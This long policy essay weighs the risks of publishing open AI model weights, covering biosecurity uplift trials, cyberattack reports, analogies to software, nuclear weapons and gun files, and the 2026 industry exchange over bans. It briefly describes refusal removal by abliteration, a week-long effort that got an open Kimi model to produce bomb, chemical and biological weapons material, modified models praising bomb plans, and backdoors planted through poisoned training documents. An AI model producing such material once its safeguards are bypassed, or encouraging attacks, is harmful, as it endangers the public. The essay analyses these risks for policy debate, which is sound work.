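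Participants in this trial mostly used closed models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the safeguards. This result also weakens the contrast between dangerous open models and safe closed ones, although test questions may get past a filter more easily than an openly malicious request would. If closed models already answer many of the questions an attacker needs to ask, publishing weights adds less to the risk.

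The two trials suggest that AI helps a great deal when the task is to produce a correct answer and much less when someone then has to use that answer in a laboratory. Averaging them to say that AI makes a novice two or three times as capable would therefore be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work, and recommends measuring information, planning, troubleshooting and physical skill separately.

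In **Amazon's trial**, participants wrote attack plans, and experts rated them without knowing who had used the model. Amazon would not have counted a modest benefit as material. An improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for those who used it to revise an existing plan.

Only the radiological plans improved enough to count. The biology plans did not, even though experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases, so expert-level answers do not necessarily produce a much better plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

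Amazon then trained the model to resist the requests that had led to the radiological result and updated its content filter. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. These measures would have been much less effective if the weights had been published.

### From a trial to a pandemic

All three trials tested people with little training. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology researcher who already has the skills and gets help with the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly distinguishes a lone beginner, who may gain information and still fail at the physical work, from an organised group, which can pool skills and equipment and make practical use of what it learns. The best trials may therefore provide little evidence about the people who worry experts most.

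These results are also weak evidence about the newest models. The laboratory trial used closed models from mid-2025. Judging by the lags researchers have measured between closed and open models, the best open models have since passed that general level. The trial's models had their filters off, so they were closer than an ordinary chatbot to what someone gets from downloaded weights. The trial is a rough guide to what a beginner could have done with a good open model some months later, and today's models may well help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

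Test scores are more up to date. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new open model, Beam, with 12 others on a test of molecular biology and laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 33% beats the median expert. Beam scored 48.5%, and the other models ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, the highest score, which went to Kimi K3. The company adds that the scores don't establish whether a model would improve a user's work in the laboratory, which is the most important thing to know before publishing weights. Uplift trials measure this, but running a new one for every model is hardly possible. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of which biological questions models refuse to answer, describes them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

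Even a large uplift in novices' lab skills would raise the risk of a pandemic by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated this result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by humans. A hypothetical 1% annual chance would therefore become 2%, not 5%. Nobody can check this forecast against past cases. But the forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers, so an inconclusive trial can still reduce disagreement.

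### Refusals removed in ten minutes

Press demonstrations are vivid and will reach far more people than clinical-style trials. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, removed an open model's refusals in less than ten minutes. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that removing refusals used to require a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

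These reports are good evidence that people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are published. The count is less informative than it looks, because it measures uploads, which can include many versions of the same model, and doesn't show how many people use them or what for. Schwartz himself pointed out that such models have legitimate uses, including security research.

A demonstration of this kind also can't establish uplift. Someone would have to check that the answers are correct, that they are better than what a search engine finds, and that a person could act on them. In a test that CBS News described, Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of an open Kimi model, which then produced material on bombs, chemical weapons and biological attacks. The model's offers of help are alarming, but the test had no comparison group, and a model can write a plan that sounds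 confident and is useless. Mindgard did show that the safeguards failed, and that after the first breach the model kept producing such material without further prompting.

Politicians sometimes skip these steps. After researchers demonstrated modified models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said that people could use this software to "build weapons of mass destruction". He had seen a model that was willing to discuss such weapons. The trials are meant to measure whether such a model could help somebody build one, and their results so far support a much more cautious conclusion.

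Some harm doesn't depend on uplift, though. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher who works with the group that ran the demonstration, told NPR that he was more worried about models that encourage people. A modified model may respond to a plan to make a bomb by calling it a great idea, and someone with nobody else to talk to might take that seriously. The loss of refusals could then be enough to cause harm even if the model provides no information that isn't in a library. A campaigner could use the demonstrations to make this argument without overstating what they show.

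### Misuse that nobody sees

Developers can monitor the use of closed models but not of private copies of open ones. Monitoring is how Anthropic finds the misuse of Claude that it reports to the public. Moonshot has no comparable way to learn about misuse of downloaded copies of Kimi.

This makes the published cases a poor basis for comparing open and closed models. Suppose criminals misuse each kind 100 times. If developers detect and report half of the closed cases, and only two of the open ones come to light, closed models will look 25 times as dangerous. Careful monitoring and honest reporting therefore make a company's record look worse.

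A lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence that misuse isn't happening when misuse is hard to see. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people are misusing open models for some purpose and then hears of no cases, they have less reason to lower that estimate if the misuse would be hard to detect.

| Chance that the misuse would come to light | Estimate after hearing of no cases |
|---|---|
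| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 49% |

In the last row, hearing nothing should hardly change the person's mind, and it should not make them more worried. A sceptic is right to object when a campaigner treats the absence of cases as a sign of hidden misuse, because no finding could count against that claim.

According to WXXI News, someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a criminal forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for software that removes a model's refusals. These cases show that some people with bad intentions are interested in modified models, but not how many such people there are or whether the models' answers were useful.

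Harm is often easier to see than the AI misuse that contributed to it. A hospital notices when its files are locked, and the world would notice a pandemic, but investigators might never learn that an AI model had helped, let alone which one. Failed attempts could have served as a warning, but they are the most likely to go undetected.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

The most convincing proof that a model could help start a pandemic would be a complete, working plan that a beginner had obtained from it, but publishing the plan would help anyone else who wanted one. For this reason, Gopal and colleagues left out most of their chat logs and invited readers with a legitimate interest to ask for access.

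That was responsible, but it made the argument harder to check. In a revised version of the paper, they wrote that extra training on virology articles had not noticeably improved the modified model. 1a3orn complained that they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without this training.

A SecureBio employee who defended the researchers argued that people who work on biological risk often rely partly on examples they think too dangerous to share. The same person admitted that someone who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong, and that fewer people are in a position to say so. 1a3orn thought that organisations which want new laws on the basis of secret information should meet a higher standard than others, by explaining their reasoning fully, saying what would change their minds, and paying trusted critics to examine the evidence.

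Researchers can often avoid the problem by separating the measurement from the dangerous content. The laboratory trial used stand-in tasks, and Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication before authorising it. Readers can examine the success rates and statistics without learning how to make a weapon. Just as important, the trial could have found either an effect or no effect. One of its funders was an industry body for AI safety, and the main result was still that AI made no significant difference.

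**Confidential evidence** is harder to assess. In 2023 Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models for biological risks, and that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work compared with the internet alone. The company thought the effect was small at the time but would grow, and it did not publish the data. 1a3orn called this the best evidence cited in the policy paper but still thought it was a poor basis for a law, because outsiders could not tell how large the effect was or how the experts had made the comparison.

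Government agencies may be unable to tell companies what they know about attackers, just as companies may be unable to show the public their tests. Anthropic has said that it has a limited understanding of who might carry out an attack and what abilities they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. Transformer also quotes Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what has been stopping people.

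Asking for trust is sometimes reasonable. People accept a doctor's judgement without reading the trials, but other doctors can read them. Something similar could work here if a company let independent experts see its data and publish whether they agreed with its conclusion, without revealing the details. The experts would need to be free to say they found nothing alarming, because a listener learns very little from their agreement if they can only confirm the danger or stay silent.

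### The cyber agency's report

Hacking leaves more evidence than preparations for a biological attack, and defenders have many more attacks to study. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

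This is better evidence than a demonstration because it describes what attackers are doing outside a test. It also partly solves the problem of visibility, because victims can see and report the attacks. Criminals are already using open models, which contradicts the argument that they would not bother.

The report is weaker evidence that publishing the weights caused the rise. Some attackers used resold access, and others might switch to it if open models disappeared. New tools and more capable closed models could also have contributed, so the timing doesn't establish the cause. To estimate what open models added, one would need to know how many attacks relied on them and how well the same people would have done without them.

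The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This suggests that the main effect so far has been on the price and number of attacks, and that ordinary defences still work. But a small business with outdated software may be at greater risk, since an attack that used to cost too much to be worthwhile may now be profitable.

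A campaigner can fairly cite the report as evidence that criminals use open models to do real harm, but it provides very little evidence about pandemics, which are harder to defend against. Criminals can also make money from hacking, whereas hardly anyone has a financial reason to start an outbreak. If open models help with both, evidence about hacking will almost certainly come first, and there will be much more of it, so a government that waits for equally good evidence about biological harm may get it only from an attack.

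## The word "open" and the analogies people use

When direct evidence about a new technology is scarce, people compare it with something they know. With model weights, the comparison often starts with the name, because many people call any downloadable model "open source", a term from software, where sharing has an excellent reputation. Someone who asks a company to keep its weights private can therefore sound opposed to the kind of sharing that produced Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers and, as Android, most phones.

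### A borrowed reputation

Programmers write software as source code, which is text other programmers can read. Open-source software comes with its source code and with permission to use it, change it and pass it on. The open letter that Microsoft and other companies signed in July 2026 starts with the history of the open-source movement, whose software now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

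When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source improves safety because more people can look for problems and fix them, Vox reported. In 2024 he compared Llama with Linux. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept part of the comparison in *Open-Access AI*, since a business can build on a free model much as it can on free software. But they think "open source" is the wrong name for Llama, because outsiders can adjust the model but can't rebuild it without the training data.

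According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), "source" once meant the complete blueprint, whereas open weights are only the finished product. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, likens such a release to a cake without the recipe. People can add icing but can't change the ingredients. He complains that open-weight models get all of open source's good press but few of its advantages. This slightly understates the advantages, since users still get privacy, low cost and the ability to fine-tune.

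Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told the AI Now Institute that people wrongly assume the "halo" of open source also applies to AI. She is mostly concerned about power, because someone with an open model still needs huge amounts of data, labour and computing to compete with the companies that dominate AI.

Journalists mix up the terms too. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) calls them "open-source" in its first sentence. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day that refers to open source at least 16 times, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026), although users can't see everything that went into the models. CBS News explained the difference but added that Kimi can be both, whereas *Can Open Be Too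 Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists the Kimi K2 family among models with closed data and closed training code. Even the US government's AI Action Plan equates the two terms, according to *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026).

### "Maybe too subtle for a protest"

At first Elmore tried to deny Meta the "open source" label. In her announcement of the 2023 protest, she told the company to "stop free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community" and added that, according to the Open Source Initiative, Llama had never been open source. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does hold this view. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accuses Meta of "open washing".

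The complaint was accurate. Nobel and colleagues later compared the Llama 3.2 licence with the Initiative's definition and found several violations. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, the licence banned certain uses, and Meta withheld the training data.

But the obvious way to answer the complaint is to open the model further, which is the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Richard Ngo made this point to Elmore on the forum, and warned that the complaint might backfire if it was the one that made headlines. She answered that people think well of "open source" because of its history in software, and that weights are different. Ngo replied that her own policy was even further from open source than Meta's.

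Another commenter, Ben West, defended her by arguing that if Meta falsely claimed its models were curing cancer, a critic could fairly object to the claim, even if the critic's own policy would cure less cancer. Steven Byrnes countered that if Meta gave in and took steps to actually cure cancer, onlookers would think the company had responded well, and they would be baffled when the protester came back a week later to say that this made things worse. Tyler Johnston, who had defended the vague word "unsafe", also agreed with Ngo on this point. Elmore conceded that it was "a confusing point, maybe too subtle for a protest", and in the last days before the event she removed it where she could.

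The licence gave her another problem, which nobody in the thread mentioned. The Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to rule out particular uses, so Llama's list of banned uses is one reason it fails. Meta could have moved closer to open source by deleting its ban on harmful uses, and closer still by publishing the training data, but the data might have helped attackers. Zingg and colleagues explain that attackers could search the data for languages that the safety training neglected and write harmful requests in those.

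Others make the same complaint because they want more openness. Stanford HAI calls for "truly open source" models in the title of its article on the shortcomings of open-weight ones. Marcus wants outsiders to see the training data, partly so that regulators can check it for material on biological weapons.

That last wish is compatible with Elmore's, because a developer could keep the weights private and let auditors examine the data and training code. The auditors could check whether the developer had removed hazardous biology without giving anyone a model to misuse. Zingg and colleagues looked for models with closed weights and open data or training code, and as of October 2026 they had found no notable examples. A campaigner could reasonably ask for one.

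### Five questions for an analogy

An analogy is useful if the two things are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. At least five properties matter when deciding whether to publish weights.

| | Can people copy it freely? | Can people inspect it? | Can anyone fix every copy? | Can others defend themselves? | What else does misuse require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Partly, mostly by testing | No | Fairly well against hacking, poorly against a new virus | Computing power; for a virus, also a laboratory and skill |
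| Open-source software | Yes | Yes | No, but most users want the fix | Usually, by installing the fix | Some skill |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Each state controls its own | Hardly | Refined uranium or plutonium and a state's resources |
| Pathogen genome | Yes | Yes | No | Slowly, with vaccines and treatments | A laboratory, materials and skill |
| Encryption code | Yes | Yes | No, but most users want the fix | Police can look for other evidence | A computer |
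| Gun designs | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through policing | A 3D printer or milling machine |

### Open-source software

The software analogy accurately describes how weights spread and why people want them. It is weakest on how flaws get fixed. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the people at risk are mostly its users. They have a reason to install the fix, and each one who does leaves attackers with one fewer target. Zingg and colleagues point out that fixing a model often doesn't protect people in this way, because an attacker will keep the unrepaired version and the victims may never have used the model.

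Models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a bug to a few lines of code, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Publishing everything else doesn't solve this, because a malicious developer could plant a backdoor with a few poisoned documents in a dataset too large for anyone to check properly.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. They can check software by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the result with the released version bit by bit. Retraining a model is extremely expensive, and even with the same data it would almost certainly produce different weights.

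People can still find flaws by testing an open model, and developers can apply the lessons to the next one. The July letter's claim that open weights help people discover flaws is therefore stronger than its claim that they help people fix them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn traced, suggests that publication generally helps defence more when many people will work on the defences, and less when flaws are hard to fix. Software usually has many people working on defences and flaws that are fairly easy to fix, but flaws in models are often hard to fix.

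Hacking is a partial exception, since maintainers can fix the flaws that a model finds in ordinary software. The analogy therefore gives defenders some support in computer security but very little in biology. In his reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that rigorous testing before release should settle who gains more, and that nobody should assume the answer.

### Nuclear weapons

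In 2023, after the release of Llama 2, Vox asked whether AI might be an exception to the rule that most technology is better shared. It cited the nuclear bomb as an existing exception. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because refining uranium takes the resources of a state, and the small number of owners makes negotiation possible.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does show that a person can favour open science in general and still want to limit one technology. But it wrongly implies that secrecy keeps the number of owners small. *The Right to Share Arms?*, a legal commentary on gun files, remarks that information about the design of nuclear weapons isn't hard to find. The material is scarce, and it can't be downloaded. A developer who releases model weights has already done the hard part and gives away copies of the result.

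In the comparison with nuclear weapons, advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. Yoshua Bengio notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that very few companies supply them, which gives governments some control over who can train the most powerful models. He adds that this control isn't enough if the weights get out, because using or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and doesn't need the latest chips. He also expects a treaty on AI to be harder to verify than one on weapons, since software is easy to change and hide.

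The bomb is also a poor match for the models people know. A bomb has only one use, and someone who has just planned a holiday with a chatbot will probably find the comparison absurd. In the protest thread, Johnston compared AI to nuclear power stations, which are useful but must meet many safety requirements before anyone may run them. That is a good argument for testing models before release. The analogy fits less well after release, because a regulator can shut down a power station but can't recall released weights.

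### A published genome

Bengio prefers an analogy from biology. He asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and tells anyone who finds the answer obvious to think twice about publishing the weights of very advanced AI.

One reader of the essay replied that the US National Institutes of Health already publishes the genome of variola major, which causes smallpox. Public institutions have therefore not given Bengio's "obvious" answer. The reader argued that anyone who uses the analogy must either say that publishing the genome was a mistake or explain why weights are more dangerous. Another reader did think it was a mistake, but admitted that this was a minority view among scientists.

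The reply refutes the analogy as an appeal to common sense, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is safe. A genome is only information, and someone would need a laboratory, materials and a lot of practical skill to do harm with it. Scientists can also use the same sequence to develop tests and vaccines. The smallpox case suggests that publishing dangerous information can be tolerable as long as the practical obstacles to misusing it remain.

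Unlike a genome, a sufficiently capable model might lower one of the obstacles by answering a beginner's questions and helping them work out what went wrong. This is the best reason to treat weights more cautiously than a genome, but it is a forecast. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to novices' success. A model also has far more harmless uses than a smallpox genome, so withholding it gives up more benefits.

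The analogy explains permanence very well. If the National Institutes of Health deleted its copy of the smallpox sequence, nobody would expect the sequence to disappear from every laboratory computer.

### Encryption code and gun files

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US export rules required the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. A trial court and an appeals panel ruled for him, reasoning that people use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the department settled first and let him publish.

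*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes how this history entered the debate about AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the NTIA warning that export controls on weights might violate the right to free speech, and citing the cases about code. Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, disagrees. He argues that an engineer can read a short program and follow the idea, but a list of billions of numbers means nothing to anyone until a computer runs it.

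The encryption analogy is a fair warning that governments may try to restrict useful technology and later have to back down, but it is less helpful for judging the size of the danger. Encryption mainly protects its users, and although it also helps criminals hide, it doesn't give them a new way to kill. The precedent is also narrow. *Untangling AI Openness* points out that governments tried to restrict particular kinds of code, such as encryption and tools for copying DVDs, but never came close to outlawing open-source software in general.

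Publishers of gun designs adopted the encryption argument, according to Reason's *When Code Is Speech, Tech Like 3D-Printed Guns Sees Greater Protection*. The best-known case began when Defense Distributed, a non-profit that promotes access to weapons, put files for a plastic pistol online. In May 2013 the State Department asked the group to remove them. Defense Distributed complied, but other people kept sharing the files on sites such as The Pirate Bay, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (5th Cir. 2016).

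Defense Distributed wanted permission to publish more designs while its lawsuit continued, and the court upheld a refusal. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, the judges reasoned that the files "would never go away", so temporary permission would in effect be permanent for everything published in the meantime. This is close to the argument from option value, since a court that keeps a ban in place during the trial can still lift it afterward.

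Gun files are the closest of these comparisons to weights in what a user needs. Von Sohsten writes in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that anyone with a consumer 3D printer and an internet connection can turn such a file into a working gun within hours. But a gun file is for making a gun, while most people who download a model want help with something harmless, so restricting weights deprives the public of much more. The comparison also understates the possible harm from weights, because a single printed pistol can't start a pandemic. In the United States, it also brings up the long-running dispute over gun rights, which may put off people who would otherwise have agreed.

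The law on gun files is still changing. In *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier*, Everytown Law, which supports gun control, welcomes a ruling by another appeals court that many kinds of code get no free-speech protection. These cases are about what a government may forbid, but a company with the legal right to publish its weights may still have good reasons not to.

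### A helper you take home

The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos gave CBS News an analogy that requires no knowledge of source code or export rules. He compared an AI model to a helper. Some companies "control the interaction you have with the helper", while others let you take the helper home and do whatever you want with it.

This analogy explains who is in charge in a couple of sentences, without technical terms. A listener can see why a company can step in when the helper works on its premises but not when the helper is in somebody's house. The analogy covers the first steps of the argument, where newcomers often get stuck. It also makes the appeal of open models easy to understand, because plenty of people would rather not have a company listening in.

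The helper analogy doesn't convey that release is permanent. A company can call a helper back, and a helper can only be in one house at a time. People may also assume that a decent helper would refuse to do something terrible, but the owner of a model can remove its refusals. A fuller version that still works in everyday conversation might be: "Anyone can take home a copy of the helper, change what it is willing to do and make more copies. The company can't call any of them back."

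Marcus also compares retraining an open-weight model to adopting an adult stray dog, which will never be quite like a dog you raised yourself. The comparison fairly describes trying to give a model new abilities or remove deep flaws. But it is badly misleading about safeguards, since the Financial Times and Alice removed a model's refusals in less than ten minutes.

The usual image for permanence alone is the genie that can't be put back in the bottle. Vox used it in 2023 to explain why dangerous tendencies would remain in an open model after people discovered them. Others use it to argue that regulation is pointless because the genie is already out, an argument Bengio answers in part of his essay. Anyone who uses the image should say which model they mean, because nobody can recall Kimi K3, but Moonshot can still decide what to do with its unpublished models.

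## Who is speaking, and why listeners doubt them

Most people cannot test an AI model themselves, so they judge a warning about it partly by who gives it. In the summer of 2026, the loudest voices on open-weight models were companies with billions of dollars at stake. They agreed that nobody can take back published weights, and none of them openly supported a ban on open models. But most of the public argument was about whether the government should impose a ban and who would profit if it did.

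### The exchange of July and August

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American users without a licence. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that officials had also looked at making American companies liable for the security of any Chinese models they host.

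Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Moonshot had told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published their open letter. It never mentions China, although a Chinese model started the dispute. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of them on release, but they reject prohibition. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

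Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not, which led to accusations that it was using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Dario Amodei replied on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot put K3's weights online. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He thought it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights were public, because the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

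His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models, wherever they came from, were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he did not think banning American businesses from using them would help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

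Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August. He argues that the main danger is concentrated control of superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), whether by a few companies, a government or the AI itself. He proposes giving it to everyone. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

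| | The July letter | Amodei | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone take back published weights? | No | No | The essay doesn't discuss it, but Meta signed the letter |
| Whom do open models help more? | Defenders | Attackers, at least as likely as defenders | Defenders |
| Should the US ban open models? | No | No | No, including foreign ones |
| Who should test models before release? | Many outside researchers, with no requirement | Developers of all sufficiently capable models must have them tested | Developers, with Meta's board checking its releases and the government seeing unfinished models |
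| Which test result should stop publication? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Whether defenders gain more

The real disagreement is in the second row of the table. The letter argues for giving defenders comparable models, and Zuckerberg adds that police, armies and other defenders have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model. He compares this to a lawsuit. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

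In a lawsuit, though, both sides speak before the judge decides. Computer security can be somewhat similar, because a company can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does. But a person can release a virus before anyone has a defence ready. Extra computing power might help scientists design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test, make and distribute it. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that produced Covid vaccines, as an example of how long that takes.

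Zuckerberg is more careful about biology than about hacking. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful examples started to appear.

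For open models, a new strategy could apply only to the next release. The letter has the same weakness if "demonstrated harms," which it doesn't define, means harm to real victims. If the term also covers dangerous laboratory results, the signatories are much closer to Amodei than they appear.

### How "ban or no ban" took over

People used "ban" for several policies with different effects. The government could stop American companies from using Chinese models, blacklist the Chinese developers, or forbid anyone in the United States to publish certain weights. The first would not have removed any copies of K3 from computers abroad. Only the third restricts the release of weights, and the July reports were mostly about the other two.

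The fear of a ban was reasonable, since officials were discussing restrictions. But the focus on a ban let the signatories oppose one without saying whether any model was too dangerous to publish, and Amodei had to spend much of his statement denying support for a ban he had not proposed. Axios reported in its headline that he did not support a ban. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably have concluded that he had no objection to publishing powerful models.

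Amodei's statement doesn't set out what should happen to a model that fails the mandatory tests, which is the hardest part of his proposal. If regulators can block its release, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing some models. Otherwise, the tests only inform the public about a release that nobody can reverse. Amodei rejects a ban on open models "as a category", which is compatible with blocking particular ones. His statement also doesn't define "sufficiently capable".

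A reporter could have asked all of them whether they would publish the weights of a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Anyone who said no would be accepting that weights should not be released above some level of capability, and they could then debate how to measure that level. If someone said yes, the public would know where that person really disagrees with Amodei.

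### What each side stands to gain

Cheap open models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. In August the company had annualized revenue of $65 billion and was preparing to go public, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. OpenAI also earns most of its money from closed models. Both companies had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

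That report doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei. He openly supports limits on chip sales and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hurt Chinese rivals without banning open models. An earlier Times report is harder to reconcile with his statement. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, it described Anthropic and OpenAI lobbying privately to restrict the Chinese open models themselves, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times. The newspaper has its own interest, since it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

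The **signatories** gain from open models too. Microsoft and Google sell access to them through their cloud services, and Nvidia makes the chips that run them. Many signatories would also like OpenAI and Anthropic to have less power over the market. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money, with security as an afterthought.

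**Meta** makes its money from advertising, which brought in 59.36 billion dollars in a single quarter. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay never mentions it. Unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta had no cloud service for selling AI, so it benefited when other companies hosted its models, according to analysts cited by Columbia Journalism Review in 2024. Such a company loses little by giving weights away, and may weaken rivals that charge for theirs.

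None of this shows who is right about defenders or viruses. A speaker's interest in a claim makes it weaker evidence, because they might have made it even if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new open model is dangerous, and then hears a warning. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance they would warn if the model is dangerous | Chance they would warn if it is safe | Listener's estimate after the warning |
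|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor that always warns | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A competitor that often exaggerates | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| An independent tester | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| The company that publishes the model | 30% | 2% | 94% |

A warning from a competitor that always warns is no evidence either way, so the estimate stays at 50%, and a listener who concludes from it that the model is safe is mistaken. The last row shows why admissions against a speaker's interest deserve attention. Companies that profit from open weights conceded in the letter that nobody controls the weights after release, and Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

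Checking the claim itself is better still. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. A sceptic could doubt the warning because the two companies compete, but Z.ai had already held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified it as the most cyber-capable open model so far. Being the most capable doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but listeners had evidence for the concern beyond Anthropic's warning.

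Checking a warning can also weaken it. The British and American institutes found K3 significantly less capable at hacking than other leading models in a joint test published the day before the letter, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Anyone who wanted to restrict K3 because of cyberattacks had a weak case that week, whatever their motives.

A person can also accept a claim and distrust the person who makes it. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, which campaigns for digital rights, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI is important, even though he finds him "annoyingly out of touch". Lane added that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

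### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He meant that Anthropic was using fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. He also called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that it would create long queues and hold the United States back against China.

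Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, including itself, and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models.

People can check much of this without guessing at anyone's motives, by reading a bill, seeing which companies it covers and estimating what compliance would cost them. An exemption for small companies addresses the worry about start-ups fairly well, but it does less for a large publisher of open models such as Meta or Moonshot. If testers assume that users will remove a model's refusals, an open model may fail where a closed one with the same abilities passes. That result would favour Anthropic, but it could also be correct.

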